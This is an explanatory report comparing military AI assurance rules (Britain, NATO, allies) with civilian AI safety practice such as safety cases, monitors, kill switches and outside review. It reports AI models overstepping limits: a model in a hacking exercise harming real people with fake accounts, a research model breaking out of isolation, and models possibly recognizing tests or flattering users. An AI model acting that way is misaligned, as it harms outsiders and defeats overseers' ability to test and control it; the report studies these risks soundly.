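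In August 2026 the Pentagon's test office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), so people outside the Pentagon now have less to check. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) also cites a news report that the Pentagon was cutting the office's budget by 80%. Some test results have to stay secret, but a public summary can describe how many trials a system had, whether its software changed between them and who judged the results, without telling an enemy how to defeat it.

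## Trust between governments, allies and suppliers

Governments often have to rely on tests they can't fully see. A country that wants to fly a drone built and approved by another country must decide how far to rely on that approval. An armed force faces a similar decision when it buys software from a company that keeps its training data private. In both cases, the buyer has to judge the machine and also whether the institution behind it tested honestly, will report later faults, and will keep the system working in a crisis.

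### A drone that another country approved

Suppose Norway has approved a drone that finds military vehicles in aerial images, and offers it to Britain. Norway tested the drone against real jamming equipment, and the results are classified. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936, 2024) sets Britain's rules for such a case. The senior officer responsible for AI in each large defence organization must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. Anyone reusing an existing model also needs enough information about its assumptions, known errors and intended operating conditions to understand the risk.

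Norway's approval covers only Norway's use of the drone. If most of the tests took place over snow, they provide little evidence about how it performs over deserts. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out that exposure to a risk grows with how widely and how long people use a system. If the drone has one serious failure per 10,000 flight hours, a Norwegian fleet of ten, each flying 100 hours a year, would average about one failure a decade. A British fleet of 2,000, with each drone flying the same hours, would average 20 a year. Britain could therefore reasonably refuse a drone that Norway had reasonably accepted on the same evidence.

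Secrecy makes the missing evidence harder to get. In Britain, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If Norway has a similar rule, the drone's neural network may be secret, and so may the kinds of jamming that confuse it, which a British commander would particularly need to know.

Norway and Britain could divide the assurance case into modules. Adler and Klaes mention that a supplier could hide the inner part of a module to protect its intellectual property, and the same approach might protect military secrets. Britain would see a claim, such as "the drone finds nine vehicles in ten under moderate jamming", and its assumptions, but not the tests behind it. However, a careless argument would be hardest to find in the hidden part. Norway could reduce this risk by letting a few British inspectors with security clearance read that part and report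 only whether the evidence supports the claim.

Britain can also test the drone without knowing how it works. Suppose Norway reports that the drone fails on 1% of flights. Britain flies it 60 times and rejects the figure if it fails three or more times.

| True failure rate | Chance of three or more failures in 60 flights |
|---|---|
| 1% (as reported) | 2% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 10% | 95% |

These trials would probably expose a wildly optimistic claim, but would usually miss a failure rate three times the reported one. They also wouldn't check the drone's resistance to jamming unless Britain had similar equipment. Britain would have to rely partly on Norway's reputation for what the trials couldn't establish. Dstl accepts a supplier's track record only as a limited kind of evidence.

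British rules are looser when Britain supplies the AI. The responsible officer "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The ministry's documents use "should" for recommended steps and "must" for compulsory ones. The looser rule is understandable, since Britain can't supervise another country's pilots, but it means a buyer can't treat a British offer as proof that anyone has assessed the buyer's planned use.

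### NATO's principles and certification standard

Britain would have more reason to trust Norway's approval if both countries had to meet the same standard. In 2021 NATO members committed to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They wanted a common baseline to make it easier for their forces to work together.

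Of NATO's principles, governability comes closest to a testable requirement. It requires, among other things, that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A tester can make the Norwegian drone misbehave and see whether its operator can shut it down, but NATO doesn't specify how quickly the operator must be able to do so. The reliability principle requires every application to have an "explicit, well-defined" use and to be tested within that use. A reviewer can check whether someone has written down the use and run the tests, but the principle doesn't set a pass mark. The bias principle calls for "proactive steps", which almost any effort would satisfy.

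General wording was probably unavoidable, because the members have different laws and some already had national principles. But two governments could sincerely follow all six principles and still disagree about whether the same drone is good enough.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, though Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that it released only a summary at the time. According to the summary, NATO wants the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, built on a network of test centres linked to its innovation accelerator, DIANA. The centres would need to be able to tell whether an application is safe to use and follows the principles. In the case of the drone, a centre with cleared staff from several countries could repeat the jamming tests and tell Britain the result without the details. But the summary contains no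 test method or threshold that a developer could use.

NATO assigned the more detailed work to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each member country. In February 2023 the board began writing a certification standard, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence described the standard as still in development, and it is unclear whether NATO has issued it since.

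Even a finished standard might not settle whether Britain should accept the drone. NATO describes the standard as a "process standard". According to Dstl's guide, process-based assurance bases confidence on how engineers developed something, while product-based assurance bases it on the finished item, often through tests. A process certificate could show that Norwegian engineers had checked their image labels and kept proper records, but not how many vehicles the drone misses.

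The certificate would also have limited reach, because it would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies but optional for member countries. Until it is introduced, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Self-assessment is cheap and may prompt useful discussions, but it has the weakness that the Nimrod safety case exposed, since the assessors have little to gain from finding a serious fault.

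A research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a report in 2020 on human-autonomy teaming, which covered how people and machines can exchange tasks as a mission changes. Another group has studied meaningful human control, the idea that people need enough understanding, time and authority to be responsible for what a machine does. Engineers could base tests on this work, for instance by measuring how often an operator notices a wrong target in time to stop an attack. But the research groups can't impose such a test on any NATO member, and a government would still have to decide what success rate is acceptable.

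### What Britain asks a developer to produce

JSP 936 is much more demanding than anything NATO has published. It applies to most AI that the British ministry develops or buys, from drones to personnel software, and developers and project teams have to produce several things:

- a statement of the operating conditions, and tests that cover them, including unusual cases and inputs from outside them;
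- performance targets, with evidence that the system meets them;
- records of where all the training and test data came from;
- an analysis of the hazards and security weaknesses that the AI introduces;
- an ethical risk assessment;
- an account of where people exercise control and who is accountable.

A project's risk rating determines who must approve it. Projects with critical risks need approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. Individual defence organizations can usually approve projects with minor or moderate risks.

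The UK Ministry of Defence makes performance targets testable by requiring projects to demonstrate each one with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. But it deliberately provides no scale of dependability, so each project chooses its own numbers. If the AI replaces an existing method, the project may be able to argue that it needs only to be as good overall. For example, if human analysts miss 8% of vehicles, a drone that replaces them could miss 8% too. This is a sensible way to set a target, but the drone and the analysts might miss different vehicles. Analysts may overlook small ones, while an enemy could learn to hide the most important ones from the drone.

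Ministry staff must hold suppliers to the same standard as in-house developers. A company has to show that it has the people and processes to build what it is selling. If it uses open-source or other outside software, as most AI developers do, it also has to argue convincingly that using this software hasn't undermined confidence in the result. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a 2024 report by the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, offers a template for a system card, a standard summary of an AI system that a supplier could give a buyer.

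When the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, it admitted that the document was an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. The ministry has since appointed the responsible officers, as its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes. Its Defence AI Centre has also issued a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence suppliers will need.

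The ministry requires staff to monitor a system "at an appropriate rate" after deployment, but according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, this has not yet led to concrete contract terms. A June 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. That is also the main difficulty with the Norwegian drone, because a British officer has to be satisfied but the published rules don't say how much evidence should be enough.

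### Canada, Australia and the European Defence Agency

Canada's best-known contribution is IMPACTS, a model of trust that Ming Hou and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada published in 2021. The letters stand for intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. The model guides the design of machines that people can work with. Intention, for instance, concerns whether the machine supports its human partner's goals, which is similar to how Razin and Alexander redefine benevolence. A developer could organize tests under the seven headings, but would have to choose the measures and pass marks. Two companies could therefore both claim to have followed IMPACTS while offering evidence that a buyer couldn't compare.

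Australia founded its Trusted Autonomous Systems centre in 2018. The centre supported the legal and ethical work on Athena AI, and some of its staff contributed to Australia's ethics method. In 2022 it published a voluntary code of practice for designing, surveying and operating uncrewed vessels. The code may be the centre's most practical result for trust between institutions, because owners, surveyors and regulators can all work from the same document. The centre was not a regulator and could not require developers to produce anything. Its original federal funding was for seven years, and it is unclear whether the centre is still operating in late 2026.

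The European Defence Agency's May 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, discusses standards, testing, human factors and ethics, and recommends further work. It is useful partly because the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so European armed forces can't simply adopt the evidence that the Act requires from civilian developers. But the paper is advisory and does not require companies to produce anything.

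| | What the developer produces | Compulsory? | Common pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 | Performance evidence, operating conditions, data records, risk assessments | Yes, for most of the ministry's AI | No, each project sets its own |
| Canada: IMPACTS | A design that addresses seven qualities | No | No |
| Australia: ethics method | A checklist and risk matrix, and a fuller plan for riskier programs | No, at publication | No |
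| European Defence Agency: white paper | Nothing specific | No | No |
| NATO: planned certification standard | Probably evidence of a sound process | For NATO's own bodies, once issued | Unclear |

Of these, only the British document would require a project team to gather most of the evidence a foreign buyer needs. It would still be of limited help if the team couldn't share that evidence abroad.

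### When an ally changes its policy

Trust between allies also depends on whether their policies stay compatible. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that European governments had assumed that US policy would stay within NATO's principles and that weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. The brief argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy to compete with China. It concludes that Europe must be able to use military AI without American help.

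There is good evidence that US priorities have changed, but it doesn't show that any particular American weapon breaks the principles. Directive 3000.09's requirements for testing and human judgment predate the change, and the White House memorandum that ordered the directive's revision still calls for reliable and controllable AI. A European government could only partly check whether an American weapon follows the principles, because they contain few testable requirements. It would learn more by writing its own requirements into the purchase contract, such as the right to test each software update before installing it.

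### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A buyer can also lose confidence in a supplier without finding any fault in the product. The American AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

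On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and also defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had to challenge the two legal bases in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association and opposes the ruling that went against Anthropic.)

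The Pentagon argued mainly that it "need not rely on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere" with essential operations, as Eastman (2026) put it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. Anthropic replied that Congress wrote the law to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, and that it was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. It also argued that the government was punishing it for publicly opposing the two uses.

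### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

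On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk in terms of acts such as sabotaging or "otherwise manipulating" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. The judges disagreed mainly about whether such acts require bad intent. The majority thought they did not, because it read "deny" as simply declining to allow something, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. It also held that courts should defer more to the Pentagon on national security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion and doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

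Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but their reasoning conflicts. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights, and the appeals court rejected that claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also said it never received the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, Morse expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by then.

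### Control of the model and its uses

The dispute was about restrictions on Claude's use, not how well it performs. The majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable for military operations, citing the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. A less accurate model with no restrictions would have avoided the dispute. If Claude answered 99 out of 100 intelligence questions correctly, raising that to 100 wouldn't reassure a commander who feared that the supplier might block a mission, nor would it address Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance.

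Testers could address part of the Pentagon's concern by counting how often a model refuses tasks that the contract allows, and by keeping a fixed copy on military computers so that the supplier couldn't change the model unnoticed. But they couldn't test how the supplier would behave in the next negotiation, or whether it would offer the next version on the same terms.

Each side has a reasonable point. A commander who loses essential software during an operation is in equal trouble whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. But a customer who learns of a restriction in advance can plan around it or buy from someone else, which isn't possible with hidden sabotage. The designation went further than a decision not to buy, because it also limited what other contractors could use. The Pentagon could reply that an operation may depend on a contractor's software as much as on the Pentagon's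 own.

The majority's reading also makes the label "supply-chain risk" less informative, because it can now describe either a company that hides a back door in its software or one that openly enforces its contract. An allied government deciding whether to buy from the same company would want to know which one it is dealing with, because tests and inspections might find a back door, while a disagreement about permitted uses calls for negotiation.

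Governments can settle some questions of control before they depend on a system. JSP 936 advises British officials to agree on who owns the data, models and tests, and to secure access to them while the system is in service. Officials should also check that foreign export controls leave Britain free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate it. For the Norwegian drone, Britain could ask for a copy of the network and enough of its training data to retrain it if Norway stopped supplying updates. If Norway refused because the data is secret, Britain would at least know before buying that it could operate the drone only as long as Norway was willing to support it.

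## What civilian AI safety could borrow or avoid

Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model that can draft a letter, search a company's files or repair a program. Developers call such a model an agent when they connect it to tools, like email or a web browser, and let it work through a task by itself. An agent is an autonomous system, but defence researchers developed most of their methods for machines with one job, such as taxiing an aircraft or shooting down missiles.

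### What the defence methods need

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and bank account and asks it to pay suppliers. The table compares this agent with the taxiing aircraft on five conditions that defence methods tend to need.

| Condition | Taxiing aircraft | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | Stay within 1.5 m of the centreline | Exact for "pay at most £5,000 a day", but not for "act in the company's interest" |
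| Bounded operating conditions | One runway, in dry daylight | Any email that anyone sends |
| A measurable danger | Distance to the edge of the pavement | Money leaving the account, but not a misleading reply to a supplier |
| A safe fallback | Stop | Stop and wait for a person, unless a payment is urgent or half finished |
| The same behaviour in tests and in use | The network has no way to recognize a test | The model may recognize a test |

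No method needs all five. A proof needs a specification, a run-time monitor needs a measurable danger and a safe fallback, and a test record is useful only if the system behaves in service as it did in tests.

The company can meet more of the conditions by narrowing the task, for example by letting the agent pay only the company's existing suppliers. The developer that trained the model can't do this, because it doesn't know what its customers will ask for. A method may therefore be useful to a company that uses an agent but of little help to the developer.

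### Models that may recognize a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

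Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the evaluation.

Suppose an agent misbehaves on 20% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognized 95% of tests, testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of runs. If it recognized every test, 3,000 clean runs would seem to put its failure rate below 0.1%, even though it would still misbehave on 20% of real tasks.

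Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by basing the test on real work. OpenAI, for example, replays records of its staff's programming tasks to see how a new model would have behaved. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show that the model treats the replay as real. Until researchers can measure how often models recognize tests, a good test record will be weaker evidence for an agent than for the taxiing aircraft.

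### Naming the decision and who makes it

The easiest practice to borrow is to state whose confidence a developer needs and for which decision, as Tate's definition of assurance requires. This practice depends on none of the five conditions. The question "Is this model safe?" is too general to answer usefully, because a research manager deciding whether to continue training needs different evidence from a hospital deciding whether to let the model schedule operations.

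OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, takes a step in this direction. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the stages roughly as follows. "Alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that flag or block dangerous requests and actions.

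| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet think alignment alone can prevent harm. At the next stage, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer applies and OpenAI relies more on alignment. The review before that stage therefore has to establish alignment, the property that is hardest to test, using tests that the model may recognize.

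### Granting authority one task at a time

The Pentagon's idea of task-based certification suits the payment agent. The company could first let it draft payments for a person to approve, then let it pay invoices under £100 from known suppliers, and raise the limit as its track record grows. A mistake at an early step would cost little, and each claim about the agent's reliability would be narrow enough to check.

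Agents worsen one weakness of this method because their tools combine so easily. Reading confidential files and sending email are both ordinary tasks, but an agent that does both can leak the files. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A company could test the pairs, but it couldn't test every order in which the agent might use its tools over a day's work. It would do better to withhold combinations of tools that the task doesn't need.

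The developer may also replace the underlying model every few months. The company then has to decide how much of the old record still counts, as test engineers did with the changing software in the X-62A. A cautious company would tighten the agent's limits after each change and relax them as evidence comes in.

### Measuring what users approve

Many AI agents ask their users to approve risky actions. Neither a trust survey nor the overall approval rate shows whether users approve the right ones. As with the drone's vehicle labels, the company has to count the harmful actions users approve separately from the harmless ones they refuse.

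This method transfers well, and civilian developers have an advantage over defence researchers, who often have only a dozen pilots to study. A software company may have thousands of users whose decisions it can record. It can also plant harmless errors in tasks where the right answer is known. But the method is much less useful for tasks such as career advice, where nobody can say which suggestions the user should have rejected.

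Asking people to approve fewer actions may also help. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its programming agent to turn on a feature that assesses each action and refers those that look risky to them. Fewer requests should leave people more attention for each, but people who see only flagged actions won't catch the risky ones the feature misses. To judge whether this works, OpenAI would need to count both the risky actions the feature misses and the safe ones it flags.

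### Limits on what an agent can do

Run-time limits work for agents when a simple rule can describe the danger. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment that would take the day's total over £5,000, and engineers can verify that code without understanding the model. They can also verify code that stops an agent from deleting files or contacting addresses outside an approved list.

A barrier function requires a numerical measure of how close a vehicle is to harm, and nobody has such a measure for some dangers, such as a misleading paragraph. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many of them. OpenAI describes a case in which each of a model's steps could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and now monitors whole sequences of actions. A monitor that can judge where a long sequence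 is heading probably needs a learned model, so engineers can't verify it as they would a spending cap.

Stopping is a good fallback for training, since a halted training run endangers nobody. OpenAI has built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. If the central control fails, the research models stop too. Auto GCAS instead leaves the pilot in charge when one of its parts fails, which is right for an aircraft in flight.

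The delay before anyone gives the order to stop can matter far more than the 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot, though the company had meant to cut the agent off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the job stopped. At one action per second, an agent would take 35 actions in 35 seconds and 9,000 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 agents together on one problem.

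A deployed agent may not be able to stop safely. If it halts halfway through updating a hospital's patient records, it could leave them unusable. The hospital would need a fallback designed for that task, such as keeping the old records until the new ones are complete.

### Safety cases at AI companies

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies produce safety cases and that governments encourage companies to share them. The following year, Anthropic published something similar to a safety case, along with a review by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions.

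OpenAI moved later but more abruptly. In July 2026, one of its research models broke out of isolation and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that OpenAI paused some work and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September, the company went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

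It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It is also difficult because a safety case needs a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The context of a training run is a particular set of isolated computers, but a model on sale to the public is used in so many contexts that a single argument can hardly cover them.

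OpenAI's guidelines contain several good defences against a case written only to satisfy its reviewers, the fault that the Nimrod review exposed. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes them:

- someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk;
- the training team has to answer that report;
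- senior leaders from research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run;
- the leader responsible for the run answers for the case in performance reviews;
- auditors get enough access to check whether the case is true.

The guidelines also deal with change better than the Nimrod case did. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start a plan for pausing every affected run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. This is a simple form of the dynamic assurance case that DARPA helped fund. AI companies should find it fairly easy to adopt because they can pause training more easily than an air force can ground a fleet.

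OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. The rules also depend on employees feeling free to object, because an employee writes the dissent report that may delay the company's training run. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but a frightened employee would write a weaker dissent report either way.

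### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most developed public argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that would affect their behaviour everywhere.

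Anthropic supports the second of these with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. If the arguments were independent and each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of 3, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. If all four depended on the same ability to notice misbehaviour, and models could hide it during tests, together they might lower the odds little more than one would alone. The report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

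In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

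This qualification matters more than the agreement. An argument that a model can't do much harm gets weaker as models become more capable, while an argument about safeguards might still hold. A reader who saw only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could miss that the agreement probably won't extend to later models.

The review also drew on examples that Anthropic removed from the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to keep such examples secret, since they might help an attacker. But customers and governments then have to rely on METR's judgment, as Britain would have to rely on Norway's judgment about a classified drone test.

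METR's independence had limits too. It based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers have to take METR's word for that. A reviewer who knows about a veto may also soften criticism without being asked.

The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their analysis. This is much closer to the access DARPA gave its security testers than to the role of the Nimrod's independent adviser, which approved work it hadn't read. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's terms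 for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is reasonable for a security flaw, provided there is a deadline.

Better access has already produced a sharper disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold is less useful as an alarm if two informed parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. But Anthropic had at least stated a threshold, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't provide one.

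The review appeared just over sixteen weeks after the date it covers. Companies now release new models so often that a careful outside review may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Embedded reviewers could shorten this delay by working while the company writes its argument.

### Popularity, demonstrations and quiet weeks

Measuring safety by user acceptance is even more tempting for a consumer product than for a weapon, because acceptance also predicts sales. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and traced the problem partly to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. DARPA's triage researchers run the same risk when they treat agreement with a medic as trustworthiness.

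A demonstration can also mislead by showing that a system can succeed without showing how often it fails. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One success is enough in mathematics because others can check the proof and ignore the failed attempts, but when agents run a company's network, a single failed attempt may cause irreversible damage.

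A short record of use without disasters is somewhat better evidence, but it is easy to overrate. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the evidence. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That reasoning is sound for common, visible failures, but a short record is much weaker evidence about rare ones, and the Nimrod's 30 years of flying show why even a long record shouldn't be treated as proof.

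METR can also reject an argument while leaving its conclusion open. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of models automating research, did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The models may still be safe, just as Tate's untested bridge may be.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think developers should aim for mathematical guarantees instead of relying on tests and arguments. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components:

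- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

One argument for this approach is that no practical number of tests can rule out a very rare failure, and a capable model may behave well because it recognizes a test. A proof about what a system can do doesn't depend on catching it misbehaving. Its assumptions are also written down, so outsiders can dispute them without access to the model. If proofs covered powerful systems, governments could debate how much risk to accept instead of guessing how much there was.

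Critics mainly object that nobody can write the world model or define harm. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that science can't yet describe something like the human body accurately enough to prove that a new molecule won't injure it. Harm is just as hard to define, because a rule against deceiving people would have to distinguish a lie from a tactful omission, a joke and an honest mistake.

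Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a proof limits the chance of harm to ε when the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is δ, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of failure at one in a million, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. They can then guarantee only that the chance of failure is at most about 1%, and a better proof won't lower that limit.

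Defenders reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is cautious. Engineers who plan an electricity grid can't predict which power station will fail, but they can require the grid to survive the loss of any one. A proof that covers every such loss is valid whichever station fails. A monitor can also watch for conditions outside the model and hand control to a conventional backup, as with the taxiing aircraft. AI systems can help write the models, which people then check.

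The reply is convincing for the grid, which meets most of the five conditions. British rules require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, so operators can measure the danger, and they already know how to run the grid without AI. The reply is much less convincing for an AI model that talks to the public. A cautious model of conversation would have to allow for every way a listener might respond, which would rule out nearly every sentence.

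The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI program to try this approach. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check another AI's proposed actions against a world model before they took effect. Grants covered the mathematical tools, the machine learning and trial applications in areas such as energy. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated organization for the machine learning, because general-purpose models were improving quickly, and put more effort into tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

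That seems the right choice, since AI systems can now write long proofs on their own, while people still lack good ways to specify what the proofs should cover. It also makes the program a weaker test of the original idea. Better tools will probably help engineers secure grids, chips and ordinary software, including the computers that isolate models during training. But they would not show that a gatekeeper could control an advanced AI acting freely in the world.

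### Whether the methods suit only narrow machines

A sceptic could conclude that defence methods are made for machines with narrow uses and that AI companies would gain little from them beyond vocabulary. Patriot and the taxiing aircraft have fixed tasks, known physics and parts that behave the same whether or not they are being tested. Engineers also had decades to learn how aircraft fail, while each new generation of general-purpose models has abilities that nobody has studied.

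Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the rush to audit AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. On this view, a formal safety case could do harm by making guesses look like engineering results. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, and Haddon-Cave would probably have criticized its length.

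Defence methods that need exact specifications or a trustworthy test record mostly do not transfer to civilian AI safety. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is honest, and passing many tests is weak evidence if the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Defence researchers had the same trouble with learned components, and they got better results by isolating those components than by trying to prove them safe.

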